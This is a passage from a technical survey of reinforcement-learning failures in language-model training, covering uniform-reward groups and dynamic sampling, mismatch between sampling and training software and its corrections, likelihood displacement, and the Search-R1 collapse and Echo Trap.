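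If a share u of groups is uniform, filling the batch takes about 1/(1 − u) times as many groups. That is 1.8 times as many when u is 44% and 13 times as many when it is 92%, so training needs more sampling as the model masters its problems. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to judge image quality, used dynamic sampling to eliminate uniform groups, which had made up 15.75% of the total. Results were slightly better, but this took 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per epoch, and the project went back to GRPO. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) needed up to three to nine times as many samples per batch. Some of the wasted samples were in usable mixed groups that didn't fit in the batch, and the project began saving these for the next one. *DAPO* reports little change in overall training time, because each step has to wait for the longest answers anyway and the run needs fewer steps.

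Dynamic sampling also favours problems of medium difficulty. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that with a fixed group size, the filter discards most attempts at hard problems, and proposes giving those problems more attempts. At a 5% solve rate, every attempt fails in 66% of groups of eight, but in only 4% of groups of 64.

Two other criticisms of dynamic sampling are less convincing. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) calculates that on hard problems it increases the average penalty on wrong answers much more than the average reward for right ones. The average penalty rises because the filter removes many wrong answers whose advantage was zero. The advantages within each surviving group are unchanged and still sum to zero. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling held accuracy back after a peak near step 75. It attributes this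 to the filter removing correct answers from within a group. DAPO's published rule doesn't do that, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

Trainers can replace problems the model has mastered with harder ones, but if the new problems are too hard, every attempt fails and the scores are again identical. In the *Advantage Collapse* study, final accuracy was 63.0% after training on problems that a small reference model solved 10–30% of the time, but 42.0% after training on problems it solved less than 1% of the time. Some projects periodically re-sort their problems by difficulty, but *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the difficulty estimates lag behind the model, which changes at every step.

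The *Advantage Collapse* study proposes virtual samples, which are made-up reward values with no text attached. When the uniform share passes a moving threshold, the method adds these values to each uniform group before computing its mean and standard deviation. For example, if 55% of the groups are uniform, a group of eight gets six extra values. In an all-correct group, the extra values are evenly spaced from 6/7 down to 1/7, and each real answer gets an advantage of about +0.73. In an all-wrong group, the extra values are positive numbers up to 0.1, and each real answer gets an advantage of about −0.73.

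All eight answers still have the same advantage, so the update makes them all more likely if they were correct and less likely if they were wrong. The paper proves that this raises the solve rate on average. But the average increase is small for a model that almost always fails, because making a few wrong answers less likely mostly makes other wrong answers more likely.

Across six Qwen2.5 models, virtual samples cut the uniform share from 28–45% to 11–18% and raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 points over GRPO. The study doesn't compare them with dynamic sampling. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, five of the six models trained with virtual samples scored lower than their untrained versions. The largest model fell from 89.2% to 77.4%, though plain GRPO left it even lower, at 71.8%. Part of the drop may come from the testing, since the untrained models were each given the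 better of their scores on two prompts.

A graded reward can also make exact ties rarer by giving partial credit, for instance for the share of tests a program passes. Verma recommends partial credit when the reward stays stuck at zero. But the scores may then differ only slightly, and GRPO magnifies small differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes this problem in a model that recommends items, with rewards based on the choices of up to 40 people. If every other attempt in a group fails, an attempt that matches one person's choice can get the same advantage as one that matches all 40. One run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps, as its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. A different model trained normally once the project added a control on length, so the failure isn't inevitable. Dividing by a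 standard deviation taken over the whole batch avoids the magnification.

### What still moves the weights

If the objective contained only the reward and all attempts in each group got the same score, training would stop. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run close to this state, in which up to 85% of groups gave no gradient and the policy was "effectively frozen". Such a run plateaus rather than collapses. For it to collapse, something other than a useful reward signal has to change the weights.

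The KL penalty can do this because its gradient doesn't depend on the rewards. It pulls the model toward the reference policy, which can undo part of what the model has learned. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of models trained as agents, argues that such regularization dominates the updates when rewards vary little. The model's reasoning then turns into a template that hardly depends on the problem. The study's remedy is to update only on the problems with the most varied rewards.

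Length and format terms in the reward can break a tie for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose all eight answers are correct, but one is slightly too long and loses 0.01 of its reward. The mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the long answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as a single wrong answer would get among seven correct ones. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) warns of the same effect when nearly all answers in a group are correct. In an all-wrong group, the model would learn to write shorter or better-formatted wrong answers. DAPO's filter drops all-correct and all-wrong groups because it counts correct answers and ignores the length penalty.

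The reward gradient also gets noisier when few groups are mixed. In a batch of 512 problems with 90% uniform groups, only about 51 groups determine the gradient, and its random error relative to the signal is about three times as large as it would be if all 512 were mixed. The steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient, because AdamW, the optimizer DAPO used, scales them by the gradient's recent size. At a solve rate of 1%, most mixed groups contain a single correct answer, so one lucky guess can receive an advantage of +2.65.

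### A model that could not recover

The failed Clip-Cov run in Yu and colleagues' study shows how damaging it can be when every attempt fails. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. The researchers trained the model for one pass over 8,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem, and rewarded only correct final answers in the required box. After accuracy fell, answers ran to the length limit and almost none contained a box. Around the time of the failure, most updates had no differences in reward and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

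If only 1% of answers contain a box, the solve rate can't exceed 1%, and at least 92% of groups of eight answers are all wrong. At a solve rate of 0.2%, the share of all-wrong groups rises to 98.4%, leaving about one group with both right and wrong answers for every 63 problems. These percentages come from test problems, but the model probably did about as badly on the training problems.

A response cut off before its boxed answer scores zero however good its reasoning is, so the model gets no reward for coming closer to a proper ending. A length penalty wouldn't help if every response hit the limit, because all of them would lose the same amount. Clip-Cov couldn't help either, because it only removes tokens from the update.

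The remedies would also work poorly here. Dynamic sampling would have to generate about 63 groups for each one it kept, and virtual samples would discourage the endless answers without showing the model what to write instead. A small reward for boxing an answer might restore some differences in score, but it would reward format rather than mathematics. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint could well take less compute.

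All-correct groups are less dangerous than all-wrong ones. If a model that solves nearly all its training problems begins to make mistakes, some groups will again contain both correct and incorrect attempts, and training will discourage the mistakes. This protects only the abilities that the training problems test. A model that fails every problem lacks even that protection, because its scores stay the same when it gets worse.

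Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself, but they didn't run a causal test. Their explanation also covers only why accuracy stayed near zero. Groups with uniform scores can't by themselves take a model from 60.8% to 0.2%, so something else must have lowered accuracy while the model was still solving many problems. One possible cause is that the sampling software and the training software computed different probabilities for the same tokens.

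## When the sampling software and the training software disagree

Two programs can load the same weights and still give the same token different probabilities. In RLVR, one program usually generates the rollouts and another computes the gradients, so the update is computed for a policy slightly different from the one that generated them. Researchers call this gap training-inference mismatch. This mismatch can occur even when the checker makes no errors, and unlike a shortage of mixed groups, it can damage a model that still solves many of its problems.

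### Why labs use two programs

Sampling is slow because a model generates its tokens one after another. Inference engines such as vLLM and SGLang speed this up by processing many requests at once and using heavily optimized code. To compute gradients, labs use separate training software such as FSDP or Megatron, which spreads the model over many GPUs and processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. Yao, Liu and colleagues, who proposed one of the standard corrections in 2025, describe this pairing as typical of modern frameworks.

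The sampling and training software evaluate the same formula but add the numbers in different orders, which can change the result because computers round. In bfloat16, the numbers just above 256 are two apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 256, whereas 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and small errors in one layer feed into the next.

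Some of the disagreement comes from different kernels, the small GPU programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. Even the same kernel can give different results for the same input, because many kernels split up their sums differently when the number of simultaneous requests changes. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B working on a competition problem. The sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software, using the same weights, assigned a 56% probability to a colon and a line break instead. The two programs agreed closely at most of the neighbouring positions.

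Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive to rounding differences. In each layer, a router picks a few of many sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. A tiny difference can change which experts the router picks, so the token passes through different weights.

### How small gaps add up

With μ for the sampler's distribution and π for the training software's, the gradient that the trainer actually computes is

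$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y)\big]$$

where R(y) is the reward for answer y. For this to be the true gradient of the average reward, μ and π would have to be the same. Importance sampling, the textbook repair, multiplies each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). Since the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this ratio is

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t\right), \qquad \delta_t = \log\pi(y_t) - \log\mu(y_t)$$

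with T the number of tokens and each token's probability conditional on the text before it.

Over a long response, a small consistent error distorts the ratio far more than random errors ten times as large. If δ is consistently 0.001, the two programs' probabilities differ by about 0.1% on each token. Over 10,000 tokens the gaps sum to 10, and the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Independent random errors mostly cancel. With a typical size of 0.01 per token, they sum to about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1, so the ratio is typically off by a factor of e, about 2.7, in either direction.

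The sampler draws a token more often when it gives that token too much probability, so δ is negative on average over sampled text. When the gaps are small, this average is about minus half the variance of δ. If δ has a standard deviation of 0.045, its average is about −0.001, and a 10,000-token answer is typically thousands of times less probable under the training software than under the sampler.

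The largest ratios come from unlikely tokens. *Taming the Tail* (2025) proves a bound on the gap that is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an exact relation for the ratio k of a single token:

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Here p is the token's probability under the training software, and ε is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token. If ε is 1, the ratio is 1.017 for a token with p = 0.99 and 2.55 for one with p = 0.1. On a mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of ε differed by less than a factor of two between very confident and very uncertain tokens. So the disagreement in log-odds is about the same for all tokens, but it produces a large ratio only for uncertain ones.

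Length makes the problem worse in a second way, because an early difference changes the text that all later tokens depend on. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the gradient is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length. In the paper's runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. That growth raises the limit by a factor of 9 to 16, though the actual error may be much smaller.

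### What clipping can't do

PPO and GRPO already limit an importance ratio, so it might seem that they would contain the mismatch. Whether they can depends on where the trainer gets the ratio's denominator, the token's probability at sampling time. It can recompute this probability with the training software, or it can use the value that the sampler recorded, an option known as bypass. The full ratio has two factors:

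$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}$$

The first factor measures how far the weights have moved since sampling, and the second measures the mismatch between the two programs at unchanged weights. Recomputation keeps only the first factor, which equals 1 for every token at the first update, however much they disagree, so the clip doesn't respond to the mismatch.

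The first factor does account for stale data. Many labs keep all their GPUs busy by letting the sampler continue writing while the trainer updates the model, so some rollouts come from weights several updates old. Both stale and mismatched rollouts are "off-policy", meaning that they were produced by a different policy from the one being trained. Giving the sampler fresh weights removes the staleness but not the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* cites 2026 work by Marek and Ryabinin, which found that corrections that handle stale data well, including PPO's clip, fail against numerical mismatch.

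Bypass brings the mismatch into the clipped ratio, but for penalized tokens the clip limits only low ratios, not high ones. The objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, and the loss is its negative. Suppose a token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and a probability of 0.001 under the sampling software but 0.1 under the training software. The ratio is 100. The unclipped term is −58 and the clipped term is about −0.70, so the objective uses −58 and the loss is 58. If the ratio were 1,000, the loss would be 580. The clip puts no upper limit on this loss, and the gradient grows in proportion to the ratio.

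A rewarded token with the same ratio would do no harm. With an advantage of +1.73, the clipped term of 2.08 is the smaller one, and its gradient is zero. For penalized tokens the missing limit normally helps to correct a wrong move, but here the token hasn't moved, and a numerical disagreement produces a push a hundred times the normal strength. (Pushing down tokens that are already unlikely can also enlarge gradients without any mismatch.)

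The training framework Swift has an option for this case that drops a response from the update if its off-policy measure exceeds a chosen threshold and its advantage is negative. The option is off by default.

### The evidence that mismatch causes collapse

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues at ByteDance, September 2025) drew attention to the problem. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several rounds of tool use, with 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. Four runs learned steadily for a while, then their gradients exploded and the models collapsed. The usual fixes didn't help. Some of the runs made only one update per batch, which rules out staleness from repeated updates, so the researchers examined the software.

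This is suggestive, but a growing mismatch could just as easily be a symptom of a model's failure as its cause. A later version of the post limits its claims to the runs that support them and corrects several derivations and readings of figures.

A better test needs an otherwise identical run without the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces a sampler for this called VeXact. It uses the same model code and kernels as FSDP and fixes the order of every sum, so its log-probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. The paper first compares VeXact with vLLM using REINFORCE and one update per batch, so that clipping and repeated updates can't confound the result.

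With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.534. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model without experts, also trained much more stably with VeXact.

The study then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, making four updates per batch. Reward stayed near 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps. It partly recovered, then dropped again after step 1,610 and was close to zero by about step 1,665. With bypass, reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. The pattern held on two more seeds, and VeXact also did better with a Llama model and with a different set of training problems.

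These results are the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because only the numerical difference changed. They come from mathematics problems and mostly from small models, so they don't show how many collapses elsewhere have the same cause. The final drop to zero resembles the Clip-Cov crash in the study by Yu, Li and Wu, but finding out whether mismatch caused that crash would require a rerun with an exact sampler.

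The runs also show why the problem is easy to overlook. Under recomputation, the usual estimates of KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while reward was already falling. A token-by-token comparison did reveal a bias, larger for penalized tokens than for rewarded ones. In the bypass run, reward fell without a matching spike in the loss.

According to the study, bypass fails because the optimizer improves the policy as the training software computes it, and part of that improvement disappears when the sampler runs the same weights. To test this, the researchers checked past rollouts after each of the first ten updates on GSM8K. They found that 17.3% of the tokens had become less likely despite a positive advantage or more likely despite a negative one. With VeXact, no token's probability moved the wrong way. That is surprising, because all tokens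 share the same weights and an update for one would normally affect others. The explanation is therefore less certain than the finding that bypass fails.

*LongCat-Next* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan on a model for text, images and sound, describes a related failure during reinforcement learning on image understanding. Policy entropy and mismatch rose together, and garbled tokens began to appear in the rollouts. When one of these unlikely tokens appeared in a rewarded answer, training made it more probable, which led to more garbled text and more mismatch. The effect was worst in long answers.

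As a remedy, the team's trainer discards a whole answer if the two programs' probabilities for any one token differ by more than a threshold. Averaging the gap across the answer would miss such outliers. In a 5,000-token answer with one gap of 5 in log-probability and no others, the average gap is only 0.001, yet that token's ratio is off by a factor of 148. A second filter removes answers whose entropy is far above the batch average. Reward rose steadily in the runs the report shows.

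### Rounding errors or oversized updates?

If rounding creates the mismatch, finer rounding should remove it. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) proposes replacing bfloat16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format that uses more of its bits for precision and fewer for range. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 1/128 apart in bfloat16 and 1/1,024 apart in FP16. The paper concludes that the switch "can virtually eliminate the mismatch" and that training is more stable, faster and more effective with FP16 than with the more complicated corrections.

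Zhang and colleagues disagree. Their group includes Yingru Li and Jiacai Liu, who are listed first and second on the ByteDance post. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with one update per batch. Accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch began to climb. They discarded groups in which every answer got the same score, so a shortage of groups with mixed scores can't have driven the updates. The model collapsed in a similar way when they used FP16 instead of bfloat16.

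When they cut the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed small, although the software and number format were unchanged. They infer that the size of the mismatch depends on the weights that training has produced. They hypothesize that large, noisy updates push the model into regions where small rounding errors have large effects. The norm of the gradient rose late in training, which they take as a sign of growing noise, because a model that has already fitted its problems should have less left to learn.

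A lower learning rate helps against noise because, for small steps, the expected progress per update is proportional to the learning rate, while the harm from random noise is proportional to the square of the rate. Cutting the rate to a tenth gives a tenth of the progress per update but only a hundredth of the harm. This argument doesn't cover a consistent bias in the gradient, whose main effect shrinks only in proportion to the progress.

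Training at the lower rate from the start would waste time, so the group designed a schedule that reacts to the length of the answers. It keeps the initial rate until some time after the answers suddenly grow longer, then halves it at regular intervals down to a tenth of its starting value. The best interval was about 1.8 times the step at which the answers grew. On the 4-billion-parameter model, where this happened near step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps both kept training stable, and 250 only postponed the collapse. On the 8-billion-parameter model, 160 steps worked best and 204 led to a decline. The schedule also prevented the collapse under FP16. But the factor of 1.8 was chosen from three settings on each of two related models, so it may not carry over to others.

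The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The VeXact runs show that removing the numerical difference can prevent a collapse without any change to the learning rate. The learning-rate runs show that the difference varies in size and that smaller updates can keep it harmless. FP16 reduces each rounding error but doesn't remove it, so it may be enough for one run and fail in a longer or noisier one. Zhang and colleagues didn't include an exact sampler in their comparison. Repeating their run with one, at the original learning rate, would show whether noisy updates alone can cause the collapse.

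Measurements by Yu, Zhao and colleagues give another reason to doubt that finer rounding is always enough. They compared the log-probabilities that vLLM and ordinary training software assigned to the most likely next tokens at 6,000 positions. On Qwen1.5-14B, a model without experts, the differences had a standard deviation of 0.079, and 0.003% exceeded 0.5. On a mixture-of-experts model from the same family, the standard deviation was 0.336, and 9.87% exceeded 0.5.

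The two programs picked different experts in an average of 3.69 of that model's 24 layers at each position. They agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The standard deviation rose from 0.240 where all layers agreed to 0.457 where seven or more disagreed. Different routing makes large gaps more common, but it doesn't explain everything, since even 0.240 is three times the figure for the model without experts. Part of the remainder may come from routing differences earlier in the text, whose effects carry forward.

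Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026), at Ant Group, also report that the mismatch gets worse in large mixture-of-experts models. A more precise format makes the sampling and training programs less likely to choose different experts, but can't guarantee that they choose the same ones.

### Which corrections delay a crash and which prevent it

Most corrections leave the mismatch in place and reweight the data. The exact weight for a whole answer is the sequence ratio above. It removes the bias, but Li and Liu (2025) show that its variance can grow as fast as (1 + χ²) to the power T, where χ² measures the gap at each token, which makes it unusable in practice. With χ² at 0.001 and T at 10,000 tokens, this factor is again about 22,000. Weighting each token by its own ratio k is far less volatile, but it leaves some bias because it doesn't correct for the text that came before. Token weights can still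 vary widely. In one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu, Zhao and colleagues found that tokens with a ratio above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

Trainers therefore limit the weights. Truncated importance sampling, an older statistical technique that Yao and colleagues applied to this mismatch, replaces k with min(k, C), often with C = 2. Masked importance sampling sets the weight to zero when k exceeds C. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that truncation stabilizes training even when the sampler uses very low precision. Several open-source frameworks, including VeRL and OpenRLHF, have adopted truncation.

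In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, most of these corrections only delayed the crash, and the runs that crashed failed more completely than the uncorrected one. Masking individual tokens didn't prevent the collapse, but truncating them did, at least for the length of the experiment. Adding the learning-rate schedule to truncation raised accuracy further and reduced the spikes in mismatch.

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, the method that came closest to removing the problem truncated the weights of individual tokens and also rejected whole answers whose accumulated mismatch was too large. With both corrections, Qwen3-1.7B closely tracked the run that used the exact sampler. Rejection worked better when it used the mismatch factor alone rather than the full ratio, which also includes the changes that training is supposed to make. The method still throws away some useful answers,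 and its thresholds are hard to set without an exact sampler for comparison.

*Taming the Tail* instead removes extremely unlikely tokens from the vocabulary during training. This avoids the tokens with the largest mismatch but introduces a small bias, which the paper bounds. It too reports stable training.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025, replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer. It takes the T-th root of that ratio to stop it from exploding, so a sequence ratio of 22,000 over 10,000 tokens becomes 1.001. This greatly reduces the variance, but it also dilutes outliers. The 5,000-token answer with one gap of 5 would have a ratio of 1.001, the same as an answer in which every token is off by 0.001.

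Routing replay applies only to mixture-of-experts models. The sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer uses the same ones. This removes the mismatch in expert choice, but ordinary rounding differences remain. The software also has to store the choices for every layer and pass them to the trainer.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues compared many of the reweighting methods, along with GSPO and FP16, on three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three seeds. IcePop masks tokens whose ratio lies outside a fixed range. Calibrated importance sampling, the study's own method, caps the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the token's probability and λ is 2.3 by default. The cap is therefore 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and 1.023 for a token with a probability of 0.99.

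| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Truncated token ratio, C = 2 | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Truncated sequence ratio | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Masked sequence ratio | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
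| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The uncorrected models all finished above their starting points, so these figures provide little evidence on preventing crashes. FP16 added at most 0.3 points, which fits the finding that changing precision alone doesn't make the sampling and training software choose the same experts. GSPO did well on the largest model but left the smallest no better than before training. Most of the differences on the two larger models are about as big as the variation between seeds.

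A badly chosen correction can do more harm than the mismatch. On the smallest model, average accuracy fell to 8.9% when the fixed cap was lowered from 2 to 1.13, twenty points below the untrained model. The lower cap affected about as many tokens as the calibrated method did, but it took most of the weight from uncertain ones. Raising very small weights left accuracy even lower, at 6.0%. All these runs used the same rewards.

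The remaining remedies make the two programs agree in the first place. Some labs save time by sampling in FP8, an 8-bit format, while training in the more precise bfloat16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) found that this combination causes a larger mismatch in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 for both sampling and training removed the part of the mismatch caused by the different formats, and training became faster and more stable.

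An exact sampler such as VeXact removes the mismatch completely, and it prevented collapse in every comparison its developers ran. It is slower because kernels with a fixed order of operations can't adapt to the batch size, though DeepSeek-V4's developers have reduced the slowdown with new kernels. The trainer then computes its gradient for the same policy that generated the answers, but an update can still make correct answers less likely.

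## How training can make correct answers less likely

GRPO raises the probability of rewarded answers and lowers the probability of penalized ones. All answers depend on the same weights, so penalizing a wrong answer can also make a similar correct answer less likely. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that when the two answers are similar, this training can move probability away from the preferred answer and toward one with the opposite meaning. As a result, a model trained to refuse unsafe requests can become more likely to comply with them. Removing the pairs whose answers have the most similar internal representations in the model can prevent this.

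Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, found a related effect in GRPO. For a problem x with a correct answer y⁺, "lazy" likelihood displacement occurs if

$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y^+\mid x) < \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y^+\mid x) + \varepsilon$$

where ε is zero or a small positive number. The definition covers correct answers that lose probability and also those that barely gain any. Deng and colleagues trace both to the penalties on wrong answers.

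### Two searches with different endings

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) gives an example from a model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. The question is who won the 2015 NRL grand final, an Australian rugby league match. In one transcript, the model searches for "NRL grand final 2015 winner", receives three passages and answers "North Queensland Cowboys". In the other, it searches for "who won nrl grand final 2015", receives almost the same passages and answers "North Queensland". The answer key has the full name, so the first transcript earns a reward and the second doesn't. (A person might accept the short name, but the mechanism would be the same with a plainly wrong answer.)

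The penalty on the second transcript applies to every token the model wrote, including the sensible search query. Where the two answers diverge, the penalty helps the correct one, because making the model less likely to stop after "Queensland" makes "Cowboys" more likely. Before that point, the penalty lowers the probability of steps that the correct answer also needs.

A simplified calculation, in which only the network's last layer learns, gives the size of the effect. This layer takes a vector h, which represents the text so far, and computes a logit for each possible next token. An update on token y with advantage A changes the log-probability of token y′ in another context by about

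$$\Delta \log \pi(y') \approx \eta\, A\,\langle e_y - \pi,\ e_{y'} - \pi'\rangle\,\langle h, h'\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, and π and π′ are the next-token probabilities in the two contexts. The vector e_y has a 1 for token y and 0 elsewhere, so e_y − π is the model's prediction error, which is large if y was unlikely. The angle brackets denote the dot product. Penalizing a token therefore lowers the correct answer's probability most when that answer contains the same token after similar text, and when the model had given the token a low probability.

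Suppose one of five transcripts is correct, so its advantage is +2 and each wrong one has −0.5. All five contain the same word in the search query, and for simplicity only one other word was possible there. The word had a probability of 90% in the correct transcript and 50% in the wrong ones. The dot product of the correct transcript's context with each wrong one's is 0.9, where 1 would mean that they were identical. In units of the learning rate, the reward adds 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 to the word's log-probability in the correct transcript. Each wrong transcript subtracts 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.045 from it, so the four together subtract 0.18 and the word becomes less likely in the only transcript that was rewarded. If the contexts and probabilities had been identical, the five contributions would have cancelled.

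An update that makes one correct transcript less likely can still raise the average reward, because other correct transcripts may gain more probability than that one loses. A drop in the probability of some correct answers therefore does not by itself mean that the model has collapsed.

### The collapse of Search-R1

The example comes from Search-R1, a training recipe in which a model alternates between reasoning and searching. The collapse study trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training questions came from Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, and HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. Each search returned three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model made five attempts per question, with up to three turns each, and a checker compared each final answer with the answer key. The retrieved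 text stayed in the model's context, but the loss excluded it because the model hadn't written it.

With plain GRPO, reward fell to zero in all four models within 300 steps. The study divides the process into three phases:

- **Stagnation:** reward rises, but the likelihood of correct answers hardly changes.
- **Steady decay:** the likelihood of correct answers drifts down while reward keeps rising.
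- **Accelerated collapse:** likelihood falls faster and faster, entropy surges, gradients explode and reward crashes.

Someone watching only the reward would miss the first two phases, so the study recommends tracking the log-probability of each action as well.

The study describes the last phase as self-reinforcing. As likelihood falls, the rollouts contain more low-probability tokens. These have larger prediction errors, so the penalties on wrong answers have a stronger effect on similar correct ones, whose likelihood falls further. After step 80, wrong answers were consistently less likely than correct ones, which fits this explanation. In one wrong transcript, about the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*, the model began with a long passage of nonsense and then broke the rules for calling the search tool. Each low-probability token in such a passage adds a large penalty.

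But falling likelihood alone doesn't explain the exploding gradients, because the prediction error's length can't exceed √2. With two possible tokens, the length rises tenfold, from 0.14 when the token's probability is 90% to 1.40 when it is 1%. A larger increase in the gradients needs another source, such as the importance ratios of penalized tokens, which clipping doesn't cap, or growth in the gradients of earlier layers.

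### Penalizing lost likelihood

The study's remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an answer worth keeping becomes less likely. For each token k in an action, meaning everything the model writes in one turn, it computes the loss of log-probability since sampling:

$$\Delta_k = \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_k) - \log \pi_\theta(y_k)$$

If these values sum to zero or less, the penalty is zero because the action as a whole has not become less likely. Otherwise, the penalty is the sum of the positive values. The trainer averages these penalties over all tokens in the protected answers, multiplies the result by a weight λ, usually 0.2, and adds it to the GRPO loss.

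If the log-probabilities of an action's three tokens change by −0.3, +0.1 and +0.1, the total falls by 0.1. Because the total fell, there is a penalty, and it equals the first token's drop of 0.3. If the second token had gained 0.4 instead, the total would have risen and there would be no penalty.

The penalty covers answers with a positive or zero advantage, so it can also protect wrong answers when every attempt in a group failed. Because the penalty measures changes since sampling, it has no effect on the first update from a batch if π_old is the policy at the start of that batch.

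With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, plain GRPO collapsed around step 200. A λ of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, while the run with a λ of 0.2 was still stable at step 500. The table shows average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks, as reported in the second version of the paper (January 31, 2026). LLDS-MA, the variant used for models that would otherwise search only once per question, at first exempts the final answer from the penalty.

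| Model | PPO | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS | GRPO with LLDS-MA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 30.3% | 31.2% | 36.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.5% | 33.6% | 44.1% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 43.1% | 35.0% | 48.0% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.5% | 39.6% | 48.3% | not reported |
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | not reported | 21.2% | 37.4% | 42.7% |

The GRPO figures for the Qwen models come from the original Search-R1 paper and describe the best checkpoint before the collapse, so LLDS beats GRPO even at its peak. But the LLDS and GRPO runs came from different projects, and Search-R1 allowed four turns in training instead of three. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO trails LLDS by five points, compared with thirteen for GRPO.

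*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* also reports a relative gain of 45.2% on Qwen2.5-3B in its ICML 2026 abstract. This is for LLDS-MA on the base model, but the table gives 41% for that comparison. The 45.2% would match a baseline of 30.3%, the score of a GRPO model trained only on Natural Questions. LLDS without MA improved this model by 15%.

### The Echo Trap

Training can also fail in the opposite way, when rewarded text becomes too likely. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models as agents in four environments. In Bandit, the agent chooses once between two arms. Phoenix always gives a reward of 0.15, and Dragon gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which some mistakes can't be undone. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a slippery grid where a move goes in the intended direction only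 a third of the time. WebShop is a simulated online shop.

Before training on the Bandit task, the model wrote about what dragons and phoenixes might stand for. By step 150, it wrote variations on "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" without giving a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap, because the model learns from its own rewarded phrases and repeats them until it writes little else.

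Dragon is the better choice on average, so the repeated phrase led to the right action, but the reward gave the model no incentive to keep reasoning. In Sokoban, average reasoning length fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A model trained to act without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, compared with 21.5% for one that reasoned.

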